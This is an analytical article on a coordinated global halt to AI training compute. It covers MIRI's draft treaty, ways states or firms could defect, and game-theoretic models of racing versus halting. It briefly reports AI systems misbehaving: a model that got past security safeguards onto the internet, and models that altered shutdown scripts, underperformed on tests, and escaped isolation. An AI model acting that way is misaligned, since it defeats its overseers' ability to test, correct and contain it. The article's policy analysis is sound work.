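# Holdout states and defection from a coordinated global AI compute halt

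## What a compute halt is and how it can be broken

A compute halt is a proposed agreement among many states to stop or deeply cut the computing that advances artificial intelligence (AI), either for a set time or until certain conditions are met. Its supporters mainly want time to learn how to control systems more capable than people. A halt works only while nearly everyone with enough chips keeps to it, because a single government or company that continues may develop the technology the others have given up.

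*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft of such an agreement article by article. It is the main written design, and it is easiest to understand after a brief explanation of what AI chips do.

### Chips, training and running a model

Compute means both the processing capacity of AI chips and the amount of calculation they perform. An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of multiplications and additions at the same time. Engineers measure this work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The Nvidia H100 does about 989 trillion FLOP per second in a standard number format, and analysts express the capacity of other chips in "H100-equivalents".

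An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. To train a model, developers repeatedly feed it data, measure its errors and adjust the weights slightly. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. One H100 running at full speed would take roughly 96 years to do that much computation. Two thousand of them running at half speed would take about five weeks, provided that fast cables let them exchange results constantly.

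Running a finished model, called inference, uses the model's weights to produce answers but doesn't change them. Inference needs much less bandwidth between chips than training does. If inspectors make operators connect their chips with slow cables, the chips can still serve a chatbot but can hardly train a new one, so a halt on training need not shut down the AI services people already use.

That separation between training and running models looks harder to justify than it did. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough for their everyday use to speed the creation of superintelligence. They also warned that once a model could automate much of AI research, controls would have to cover running as well as training. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced that it would wait 14 days after training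 a frontier model before using it in research to improve its successors, as Business Standard reported in *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. The wait suggests that Anthropic thinks such a model could contribute to that research. Inspectors enforcing a halt negotiated now would probably have to monitor inference too, which is harder because they would need to know what problem the chips are working on.

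### Why chips and not software

A government would struggle to enforce a ban on dangerous software without also restricting hardware, because anyone can copy software easily and nobody can recall a model's weights once its developer has published them. Scher and colleagues accept this, so they would let people keep using the models already in circulation and try to prevent only large modifications, which take a lot of chips.

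Chips are easier to police. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, repeats a common description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that inspectors can find it, governments can withhold it, and both can count it. It also helps that a few companies dominate the supply chain. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the lithography machines that TSMC depends on. China is developing its own chip industry, so this bottleneck may not last.

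Compute is only a stand-in for capability, which is what people fear. More training compute has tended to produce more capable models, but this is only an observed pattern. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capability directly, but no one can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Tests after training come late and provide weak evidence. Scholefield and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, as saying that such tests cannot certify a system as safe. The case for controlling chips therefore rests partly on the weakness of the alternatives.

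### The draft agreement from MIRI

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Two of MIRI's leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue that artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would lead to human extinction if developers built it with anything like present methods. The draft starts from that fear, and readers who don't share the fear will find parts of the draft extreme. Scher and his co-authors reply that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt, and that a government might want one for other reasons, such as mass unemployment or the danger of war.

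Power in the draft lies with the United States and China. The two would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and each could veto the decisions of a Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and adjust the technical limits. Other states would join as parties, and the council could later admit some of them as members. The justification is that most frontier development happens in these two countries and no halt works without both. It is less clear why a middle-sized nuclear power would sign, because the council's amendments take effect once its members agree, so two governments could rewrite the treaty for everyone else. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that states with significant economic or military resources will join only if the agreement suits their interests, and they leave the council's final membership to negotiation.

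The draft prohibits training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, somewhat less than DeepSeek-V3 took, and allows runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP only with the approval of American and Chinese inspectors on site. To make these limits checkable, each party would have 120 days to bring every group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared, monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

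The chip limit reinforces the limits on training. By the authors' calculation, 16 H100s running efficiently would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, so someone who stays under the chip limit is too slow to train anything forbidden in a reasonable time. The obvious way around this is to link many small groups of chips over a network, so the draft treats linked groups as one.

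Owners would keep their chips. A large data centre could stay where it is and admit inspectors, while the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a bigger site and use it remotely. Inspectors would use cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work to tell whether operators are running old models or training new ones. If inspectors could not tell, operators would have to switch the chips off. New chips would be tracked from the factory onward.

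The most contentious part restricts research. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but include them because better algorithms steadily reduce the compute that a given capability requires, so a limit on chips alone would become less effective over time. The restrictions would cover methods that make general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train, techniques for spreading training over scattered chips, and the design of better AI chips. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview and keep track of. Monitoring research is the least convincing piece of the verification scheme because, as they more or less concede, a handful of researchers with ordinary computers could work on a new approach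 without anyone noticing.

The draft also leaves the chips in existence, which shortens breakout time, the time a defector needs from the start of its breach to reach the capability that the halt exists to prevent. Scher and colleagues think a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild if the parties dismantled their AI chips and the industry that makes them, but could move much faster under their draft. They accepted the shorter breakout time to preserve the benefits of today's AI and keep the proposal politically acceptable, and they rely on monitoring and enforcement (sanctions first, force as a last resort) to compensate. In late 2025 they believed the whole package would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, though they call their thresholds guesses.

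A short emergency halt, such as the temporary cut in world compute that the programmer Vitalik Buterin has proposed, would gain a year or two at a moment of acute danger. It could work with rough measures that nobody expects to last. Scher and colleagues also want to be ready for a halt lasting decades, because no one knows how hard it is to make superintelligence safe. A halt that long would have to stay in force through changes of government and keep up with every improvement in chips and algorithms.

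### No halt is in force

No compute halt was in force anywhere at the start of December 2026, and that autumn's diplomacy had dealt with narrower issues. In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to open a line of communication, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that AI makes (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the talks contained this understanding. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

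UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to set up a multilateral framework on AI risk by the following year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) describes a US bill that would ban superintelligence permanently, but even if Congress passed it, it would bind only the United States.

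Some companies have slowed down voluntarily. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. Its smaller-scale research continues, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after an internal model got past security safeguards and onto the internet. The company in effect said in Business Standard that the pause had set it back against competitors. These pauses don't bind anyone else, and each company can end its own whenever it likes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the US government to have the power to halt development temporarily, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, but that power would also be limited, because it would apply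 only in the US.

Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer, said at a small protest outside OpenAI's headquarters in mid-November that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI takes the lead, and if only the United States slows down, China takes the lead (enikos.gr, *«Stop The AI Race»*). The protesters wanted a treaty between the United States and China.

### Four ways to break a halt

A treaty would solve Davis's problem only for as long as it held. States that join a halt are parties to it, and states that stay out are non-parties. The most familiar threat is a holdout, a state that never joins and continues the computing that the halt prohibits, much as India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and built nuclear weapons. A holdout breaks no promise, because it made none, but it can still defeat the purpose of the halt.

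In open defection, a participating government breaks the halt publicly, for example by sending inspectors home and announcing that it is restarting large training runs. In covert state defection, the government claims to comply while secretly breaking the halt, for example by training a forbidden model on undeclared chips inside a military base. In corporate evasion, a company inside a participating country breaks the halt without that government's consent. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third.

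| Kind of breach | Who acts | Is it visible? | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout | A state that never joined | Its refusal is; the scale of its computing may not be | The parties together |
| Open defection | The government of a party | Yes, from the start | The other parties, before breakout |
| Covert state defection | The government of a party, in secret | No, until inspectors, spies or whistleblowers find it | Inspectors and foreign intelligence services, then the other parties |
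| Corporate evasion | A company, without its government's consent | No, until someone traces the chips or talks | The company's own government, then the other parties if it fails to act |

A remedy that works for one row often works poorly for another. Inspections and chip registers can expose a secret project, but they cannot stop a government that is willing to defect openly. Sanctions may deter that government, but they are useless against a cluster that nobody has found. Holdouts matter even when they start from behind. Using 2025 figures, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without global enforcement, they estimated that someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These estimates cover only the time to reach the existing frontier,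 and nobody knows how much longer a latecomer would need to get from there to superintelligence.

A state can also move from one category to another. North Korea was a covert defector inside the NPT when inspectors, acting on intelligence, demanded to look into its undeclared plutonium production. It later became an open defector and then an outsider, leaving the treaty and testing a bomb in 2006, and sanctions failed to stop it.

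Covert state defection and corporate evasion are even harder to tell apart, at least from abroad. A foreign inspector who finds several hundred undeclared chips in a warehouse cannot tell from the hardware whether a ministry knew about them. The MIRI draft requires each party to prevent forbidden work by anyone in its jurisdiction, which gives governments a strong reason to police their own companies. But a government caught running a secret project could still blame a private firm, and the other parties would have to decide how much of that to believe.

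## Work out what each government gains by continuing

How much policing a halt needs depends on what a government could gain by breaking it. If every government would rather stop as long as the others do too, inspectors mainly have to reassure each one that the others have stopped. If each would rather continue while the others stop, the halt also needs penalties. People debating the AI race in public usually assume the second case. Simple game theory shows that which case applies depends heavily on how dangerous a government thinks the technology is.

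### Two governments, two choices

In a hypothetical case, two equally strong governments each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race towards superintelligence or halt. The numbers that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

A government that races alone and succeeds gains 100. If both race, each has an even chance of succeeding first, so each expects 50. A mutual halt is worth 40 to each, because both keep the AI they already have and neither falls behind. A government that halts while its rival races gets 0. Everyone loses 100 in a catastrophe, whoever causes it.

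Let d be the perceived danger, the probability that the government assigns to catastrophe if development continues. For the moment, assume that d is the same whether one government races or two. The expected payoffs are then:

- racing alone: 100(1 − d) − 100d = 100 − 200d
- both racing: 50(1 − d) − 100d = 50 − 150d
- halting while the rival races: 0(1 − d) − 100d = −100d

If the rival is going to race, racing beats halting by 50 − 50d, which is positive for any d below 1. Even a very frightened government gains by racing, because it would suffer any catastrophe whether or not it halted, and racing gives it a chance at the prize.

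If the rival is going to halt, racing alone beats a mutual halt when 100 − 200d is more than 40, which means d is below 0.30. For a mutual race to beat a mutual halt, 50 − 150d must be more than 40, so d must be below about 0.067. These two cut-offs divide the levels of danger into three ranges.

| Perceived danger | Race alone | Both halt | Both race | Halt alone | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
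| 0.05 | 90 | 40 | 42.5 | −5 | Below 0.067: both prefer the race |
| 0.15 | 70 | 40 | 27.5 | −15 | 0.067 to 0.30: prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.40 | 20 | 40 | −10 | −40 | Above 0.30: assurance game |

In the lowest range, both governments prefer the race to the halt, so they have nothing to negotiate. In the middle range, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would prefer a mutual halt to a mutual race. A treaty in this range has to change the payoffs, because a government will cheat even if it completely trusts its rival to comply.

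Above 0.30 the game is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Each government wants to halt if it is confident that the other will, and to race if it is not. Both halting and both racing are stable outcomes because neither government gains by switching on its own, so two governments that badly want to stop can still race because each suspects the other will.

The greater the danger a government sees, the less confident it needs to be that its rival will halt. If it thinks its rival will halt with probability p, halting is the better choice once p exceeds (50 − 50d)/(150d − 10), where d is the danger. At a danger of 0.31, only just inside the assurance range, that threshold is about 95 percent. It falls to 60 percent at 0.40 and 25 percent at 0.60.

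The assumption that a second racer adds no danger is doubtful. It holds if the first superintelligence settles the outcome and the losing project no longer matters, but if either project could cause the catastrophe, two racers are more dangerous than one. Suppose the chance of catastrophe, d, is 0.35 with one racer and 0.6 with two. Racing alone then yields 30, less than the 40 from a mutual halt. Racing against a rival who also races yields −40, while halting as the rival races yields −35. Halting is therefore better whatever the rival does, though only by 5 points if the rival races. A rise to 0.6 is plausible, since two projects that each carried an independent 0.35 chance of catastrophe would produce a combined chance of about 0.58, and with these payoffs anything above 0.57 makes halting the better response to a racing rival.

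The 0.30 cut-off is the prize minus the value of a mutual halt, divided by the prize plus the loss from catastrophe. If that loss were 900 instead of 100, the cut-off would fall to 0.06. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses almost the same game but gives a mutual halt a value of zero. Its cut-off is 10 percent if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

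According to the essay, the pain of losing the race doesn't appear in this fraction. It can't turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, because a government deciding whether to cheat on a rival that has halted isn't in danger of losing. But fear of losing does raise the confidence a government needs. If a rival's victory were as bad as catastrophe, the 60 percent needed at a danger of 0.40 would rise to 75 percent.

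### How a race adds to the danger

How hard governments push to develop the technology can make it safer or riskier. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyzes how rivalry affects that choice, and several later models build on it.

"Racing to the Precipice" models a number of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its project succeeds; if it fails, there is a disaster for everyone. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between teams. At maximum enmity (e = 1), a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

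Armstrong and his co-authors solved the model for teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. With μ at 2 and enmity at its maximum, their formulas produce these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even their own capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
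| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually means more danger, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so less reason to protect the value of a win. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because then only weak teams skimp on safety, and weak teams seldom win in a large field. Less enmity greatly reduces the danger. For two teams that don't know either team's capability, with μ at 1, halving the enmity cuts the risk of disaster from 50 percent to zero.

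Surprisingly, knowing more about the race can make teams less safe. A leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead, while a team that doesn't know its position lacks that incentive.

The model doesn't show whether a halt would hold, because its teams can choose how careful to be but can't stop. It is better evidence about the size of d. If two racers push each other into cutting corners, the danger with two can rise well above the danger with one, as in the last version of the worked example.

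That model assumes that the best-prepared team always wins, which is a strong assumption about research. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small advantage improves a state's chance of winning. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners gains little, so states stay careful. As it rises, risk generally rises too.

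Luck also changes how knowing a rival's capabilities affects risk. Two states that know each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart, in which case the weaker one has little reason to gamble, or that they are nearly even, in which case both gamble. Emery-Xu and his co-authors find that the first effect, which lowers the risk, is stronger unless decisiveness is high. In the case they plot, the second effect becomes stronger at a decisiveness of 6. When they let both states' tests contribute to the risk, each state takes less care, because some of the benefit of its caution goes to the other.

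Their historical cases are suggestive. In the late 1950s Khrushchev boasted of a large Soviet missile force, perhaps hoping the Americans would give up. The US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built faster. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Credible information might have prevented some of the build-up. But the authors chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it. Nobody can observe decisiveness directly, either.

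A related model, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, has a more hopeful result for rivals that are only moderately hostile, because the state that is behind holds back a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A lagging state with little capability does the same.

Designing a halt is difficult in practice because openness about who is ahead may calm governments early on, when nobody knows what will work, but alarm them later, when the route is clear and the leaders are close.

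### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the United States and China face an assurance game. They start from assumptions held by people who want America to race, namely that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, enough to defeat even a nuclear deterrent, and that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. They argue that if these assumptions are true, a race is terrible for whoever enters it.

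A rival that expects a state to build an AI system able to overwhelm every army has a reason to attack that state's data centres first. The system would also be a mortal threat to its owner if it escaped control. Even if control held, the few people who ran it could overpower the rest of their own state, which would undermine the aim of defending democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would stop if it trusted the other to stop, so inspections could be far from perfect, and that a treaty would probably need little enforcement.

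That conclusion goes too fast. They say that a "non-negligible" chance of these disasters is enough to make both states prefer restraint. A danger of 0.15 is hardly negligible, and in the worked example it still leaves a prisoner's dilemma. A government can prefer a mutual halt to a mutual race and still like racing alone best of all. So the argument needs the combined danger from war, loss of control and domestic tyranny to be large compared with the prize. It may be, but Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. (Their payoff table is also confusing. As printed, it gives 2 to a state that cooperates while the other defects and 0 to the defector, which would make cooperation best in every case. They presumably meant the reverse.)

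A frightened state might race even if it knows the danger. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If it regards a Chinese victory as no better than loss of control, it will build, knowing that it is gambling with human survival, because the 10 percent risk is smaller. For this government to prefer stopping, a treaty's inspections would have to bring the perceived chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent.

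Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, seem to take the opposite side. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) study two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. They find that countries tend to accelerate when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks. When the risks are greater, countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

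That is close to the pattern in the worked example. The larger disagreement is in the set-up. Abraham and her co-authors assume that exactly one country is certain to develop artificial general intelligence (AI that can replace people at most or all economically and militarily relevant thinking), so neither country can choose a world without it. Their model therefore describes an agreement to proceed carefully and is of little help in analyzing an agreement to stop. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, adds risks that accumulate over time to a game of this type and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

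Both camps may be right at different times. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms advancing a technology. Each advance raises the chance of a disaster that ends everyone's profits, and a firm that stops keeps earning from what it has already built. While the risk is small compared with the profit from going further, each firm continues whatever the other does. Once the risk is large enough, each wants to stop if and only if the other does. Fudenberg and Koh say the firms could also be states.

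In the model, the race ends if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, though slow detection changes this result. The firms take the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than the point at which a firm would stop even if it assumed, over-optimistically, that its rival was about to stand still. This is encouraging for a halt, but governments differ from these firms in two ways. They may hold quite different beliefs about how the danger rises, which the firms know exactly, and they can reopen a data centre, whereas a firm that stops can never restart.

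### How costly must catastrophe be before a state pauses?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, calculates when pausing becomes the self-interested choice. It responds to critics who say a moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. That is a fair objection to stopping alone, but it doesn't settle what happens if China stops too.

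The model has a frontrunner and a laggard, each of which can race or pause. The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if a racing state wins, a figure based on surveys of experts, and zero if a pausing state wins. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. In a catastrophe, each state suffers a loss of C, which can be greater than 1.

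If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability P = 1/(1 + e<sup>−Δ/σ</sup>). Here Δ is its lead in capability and σ is the uncertainty about what building superintelligence takes. Racing against a pausing rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by e<sup>B</sup>, where B = (1 − s)/σ and s is a racer's safety level, 0.85. Now let q be a state's own chance of losing when both choose alike, so that q is 1 − P for the frontrunner and P for the laggard. If its rival pauses, a state does best to pause too when

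C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e<sup>−B</sup>) × q − 1.

If its rival races, it does best to pause anyway when

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e<sup>B</sup> − 1) × q − 1.

For two evenly matched states, q is one half, and the formulas produce the following thresholds.

| Winner's advantage W | Uncertainty σ | Pause if the rival pauses: C at least | Pause even if the rival races: C at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
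| 1 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |

In the top row, both states race if they think a catastrophe is less than 1.59 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.59 and 8.86 they are in an assurance game, and above 8.86 both pause without needing a promise from the other. Roussel and colleagues call these worlds Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. In the worked example, a catastrophe is exactly as bad as a win is good (C = 1). At a danger of 0.15 the game is a prisoner's dilemma, which fits the top row.

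Their fourth world, Subversion, appears when one state is ahead. With the settings of the top row and a lead of 0.2, the frontrunner wins 88 percent of the time if both states make the same choice. It then prefers to pause if its rival pauses, whatever the cost of catastrophe (C), and it pauses even if its rival races once C reaches 1.35. The laggard won't pause until C reaches 3.56, so between those values the leader pauses and the laggard races. In this model, the losing state is the harder one to hold to a pause, so getting the leaders' agreement first may not bring in the rest.

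In the formulas, a mutual pause always solves the control problem, and one state then wins without risk. A halt that lasted twenty years without a solution would be worth less to both sides, and the true thresholds for joining it would be higher.

### How much is winning worth?

All these models assume that the leader in a race gains an advantage. If that advantage would soon disappear, racing is much less tempting. In the worked example, suppose that racing alone gains 60 instead of 100, and that two racers expect 30 each. The game then stops being a prisoner's dilemma at a danger of 0.125 instead of 0.30, and a mutual race is no better than a mutual halt at any level of danger.

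A lead might well be short. Katzke and Futerman point out that if progress is gradual, rivals can develop their own systems and keep rough military parity, so a decisive advantage requires a sudden jump. Spies can also shorten a lead. Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project, and a thief who copies a model's weights avoids most of the cost of training the model.

Better security also gives a rival more reason to attack the technology, because the rival can no longer steal it. Katzke and Futerman allow three exceptions. If the rival hasn't noticed what is at stake, there is no reason to race. The project could stay secret, but that is unlikely for something that needs enormous data centres. If the rival thinks it can win, the race is too close to leave any time for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan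 more likely to turn into war. In the worked example, adding an expected loss of 10 from war for a government that races alone would lower the cut-off from 0.30 to 0.25.

The winner also has to control what it builds. The worked example treats the prize and the danger as independent, which is convenient but probably wrong. An advantage large enough to defeat every other military would most likely come from very fast progress, perhaps from AI systems improving their successors, and that would leave little time to find control methods that still work. So a government that writes 100 for the prize ought to write a high number for the danger as well. This is the most persuasive part of Katzke and Futerman's case, but an official who believes that today's control methods will scale can still consistently expect a huge prize at low risk.

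### Leaders, companies and third states

Governments also don't calculate like this, or at least not as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues mention that an American administration faces an election every four years, so it may put keeping power ahead of the country's long-term interests. A leader's personal stakes can also differ from the nation's. A reader of the LessWrong essay commented that, for someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing, building it quickly could decide whether they die or live more or less for ever. Such a person would place a much higher value on winning.

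Some experimental evidence suggests that competitors don't weigh the danger as the models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, with a different maximum risk in each of three treatments. Unsafe choices varied with the state of the competition, but not with the level of risk or the players' own attitudes to risk. The players were individuals facing private risks, so the result is limited evidence of how cabinets would decide about a shared catastrophe. Still, if officials behave similarly, raising the perceived danger from 0.2 to 0.4 would influence them less than the arithmetic implies, and news that a rival had pulled ahead would influence them more.

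Companies have their own payoffs. Fudenberg and Koh report that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that he would prefer it. Both answers fit an assurance game. But giving them carried little risk because no one was offering such a pause, and Amodei went on to say how hard an enforceable agreement would be.

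With three or more states, a general race becomes less attractive. If three equal racers split the prize, each expects 33 even with no danger, which is less than the 40 from a general halt, so there is no longer a range in which every state prefers the race. However, the cut-off for the temptation to be the only racer remains 0.30. A halt also requires more trust. Assume that a single racer spoils the halt, that the payoffs otherwise stay the same and that states decide independently. At a danger of 0.40, a government facing one rival needs to be 60 percent confident in it. A government facing two rivals needs about 77 percent confidence in each, and one facing ten needs about 95 percent.

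Roussel and colleagues defend their two-player model because computing infrastructure and talent are so concentrated, but they expect that extra players would make pausing rational in fewer circumstances. Fudenberg and Koh are more optimistic about having many players, provided that each can observe all the others. Each firm that stops knows that the remaining firms will notice and can reason the same way about the rest, down to the last firm, which also prefers to stop. This reasoning would fail if even one state could hide its computing.

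## Find out whether governments believe in the danger

In the worked example, both governments had the same estimate of the danger. Real governments may disagree about it, and if they do, a halt can fail even with an inspector in every data centre.

### Fear of a rival, or disbelief

Suppose one government puts the danger at 0.35 and the other at 0.05. With the same payoffs as before, the four outcomes are worth this much to them:

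| Government | Race alone | Both halt | Both race | Halt alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried (danger 0.35) | 30 | 40 | −2.5 | −35 |
| Unworried (danger 0.05) | 90 | 40 | 42.5 | −5 |

The worried government prefers a mutual halt to any other outcome. The unworried one is in the lowest range, where even a mutual race is better than a halt, so it has no reason to sign anything. The worried government can work out that the other will race. Halting alone would then leave it 32.5 points worse off than racing, so it races too and ends up with −2.5 points instead of the 40 it would get from a mutual halt.

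Worried and unworried governments look alike from outside, since both build data centres and talk about winning, but they need different remedies. A worried government races because it doubts its rival. To halt at 0.35, it has to be about 76 percent confident that the other side will halt too, and good inspections could supply that confidence. Inspections wouldn't persuade an unworried government to halt, because it isn't racing out of suspicion.

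To hold the unworried government to a halt by threats alone, the other parties would need an expected penalty of at least 50 points, the gap between racing alone and a mutual halt. Evidence about the danger can partly replace sanctions, because with these payoffs the required penalty is 60 − 200d, where d is the perceived danger, and it falls by 10 points for every 0.05 rise in d. At 0.15 a penalty of 30 would be enough, and above 0.30 the government would keep to the halt without one, provided that it trusted its rival.

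Inspections can still help when one government doesn't believe in the danger. If they let the worried government spot a restart at once, and it can restart too, the unworried government can't race alone for long. It must then choose between a mutual race and a mutual halt, which differ by only 2.5 points, and a modest trade concession might cover that gap. The gap would be much larger for a government that thinks it is ahead, reaching 31 points if it expected to win a two-way race 80 percent of the time.

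A worried government may also race because it misjudges what its rival believes. If it sees a 30 percent chance that the rival doesn't believe in the danger and will race regardless, it can be at most 70 percent confident that the rival will halt, which is below the 76 percent it needs to halt too. So what leaders say in public about the danger matters even when they don't mean it.

### What American officials have said

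American officials mostly describe the danger as losing to China. During the Beijing summit on 14 May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead, as Lawder reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026). In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office.

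President Trump has also dismissed the danger itself. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for slower frontier development. Trump said the risks "won't happen", according to The Indian Express' *Let AI safety catch up*. The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026) reports his remark on 13 September that "whoever wins AI, wins".

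Trump made his fullest statement on 19 November, at the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," he said, adding that the United States would not allow it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). SI stands for superintelligence, but his administration uses the word for all AI, so he wasn't speaking only of systems beyond human ability. He called the technology "almost completely good" but conceded that it had "some bad elements".

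These remarks show both fear and disbelief, but the Shenzhen speech looks more like disbelief. A president who raced only because he feared China would have had a reason to say he'd accept limits if China did. Trump didn't say that, even though Xi Jinping was chairing the meeting. This was only one speech, though, and Trump may have been posturing.

The administration's actions are harder to interpret. InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the administration examines the most powerful models before release, under a voluntary scheme, and that in June it temporarily shut down two Anthropic models on security grounds. Officials wouldn't do this if they saw no danger, but they may be thinking of hackers and foreign spies. A government that worries mainly about misuse will restrict who can use a model, but it has much less reason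 to stop anyone from building the next one.

Some people in Washington also take the larger danger seriously. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wrote in November that Congress should "pause advanced AI development with urgency", VOA reported. Paul Christiano, who was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until this year and still advises it, thinks the odds of an AI takeover would be roughly even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) sets out his reasons. A president who shared that estimate would be well inside the assurance range. Since views among people working for the same government range from "won't happen" to roughly even odds, there is no single "American view".

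### What Chinese officials have said

Chinese regulators have been writing about loss of control for longer. They first included it in a safety framework in September 2024, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The 2025 version described a sudden "leap" in intelligence, after which an AI system might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. In July 2026 Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control".

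The latest version is *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, China's national committee on cybersecurity standards. Its preface warns that AI has begun to show signs of accelerating its own progress through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, and calls for vigilance over whether the pace and direction will escape human foresight and control. A box in the text describes models that altered shutdown scripts to continue a task, models that deliberately did worse once they noticed a test, and models that broke out of isolation and into real outside systems to raise their scores. The framework also proposes work on shared norms for catastrophic AI risks.

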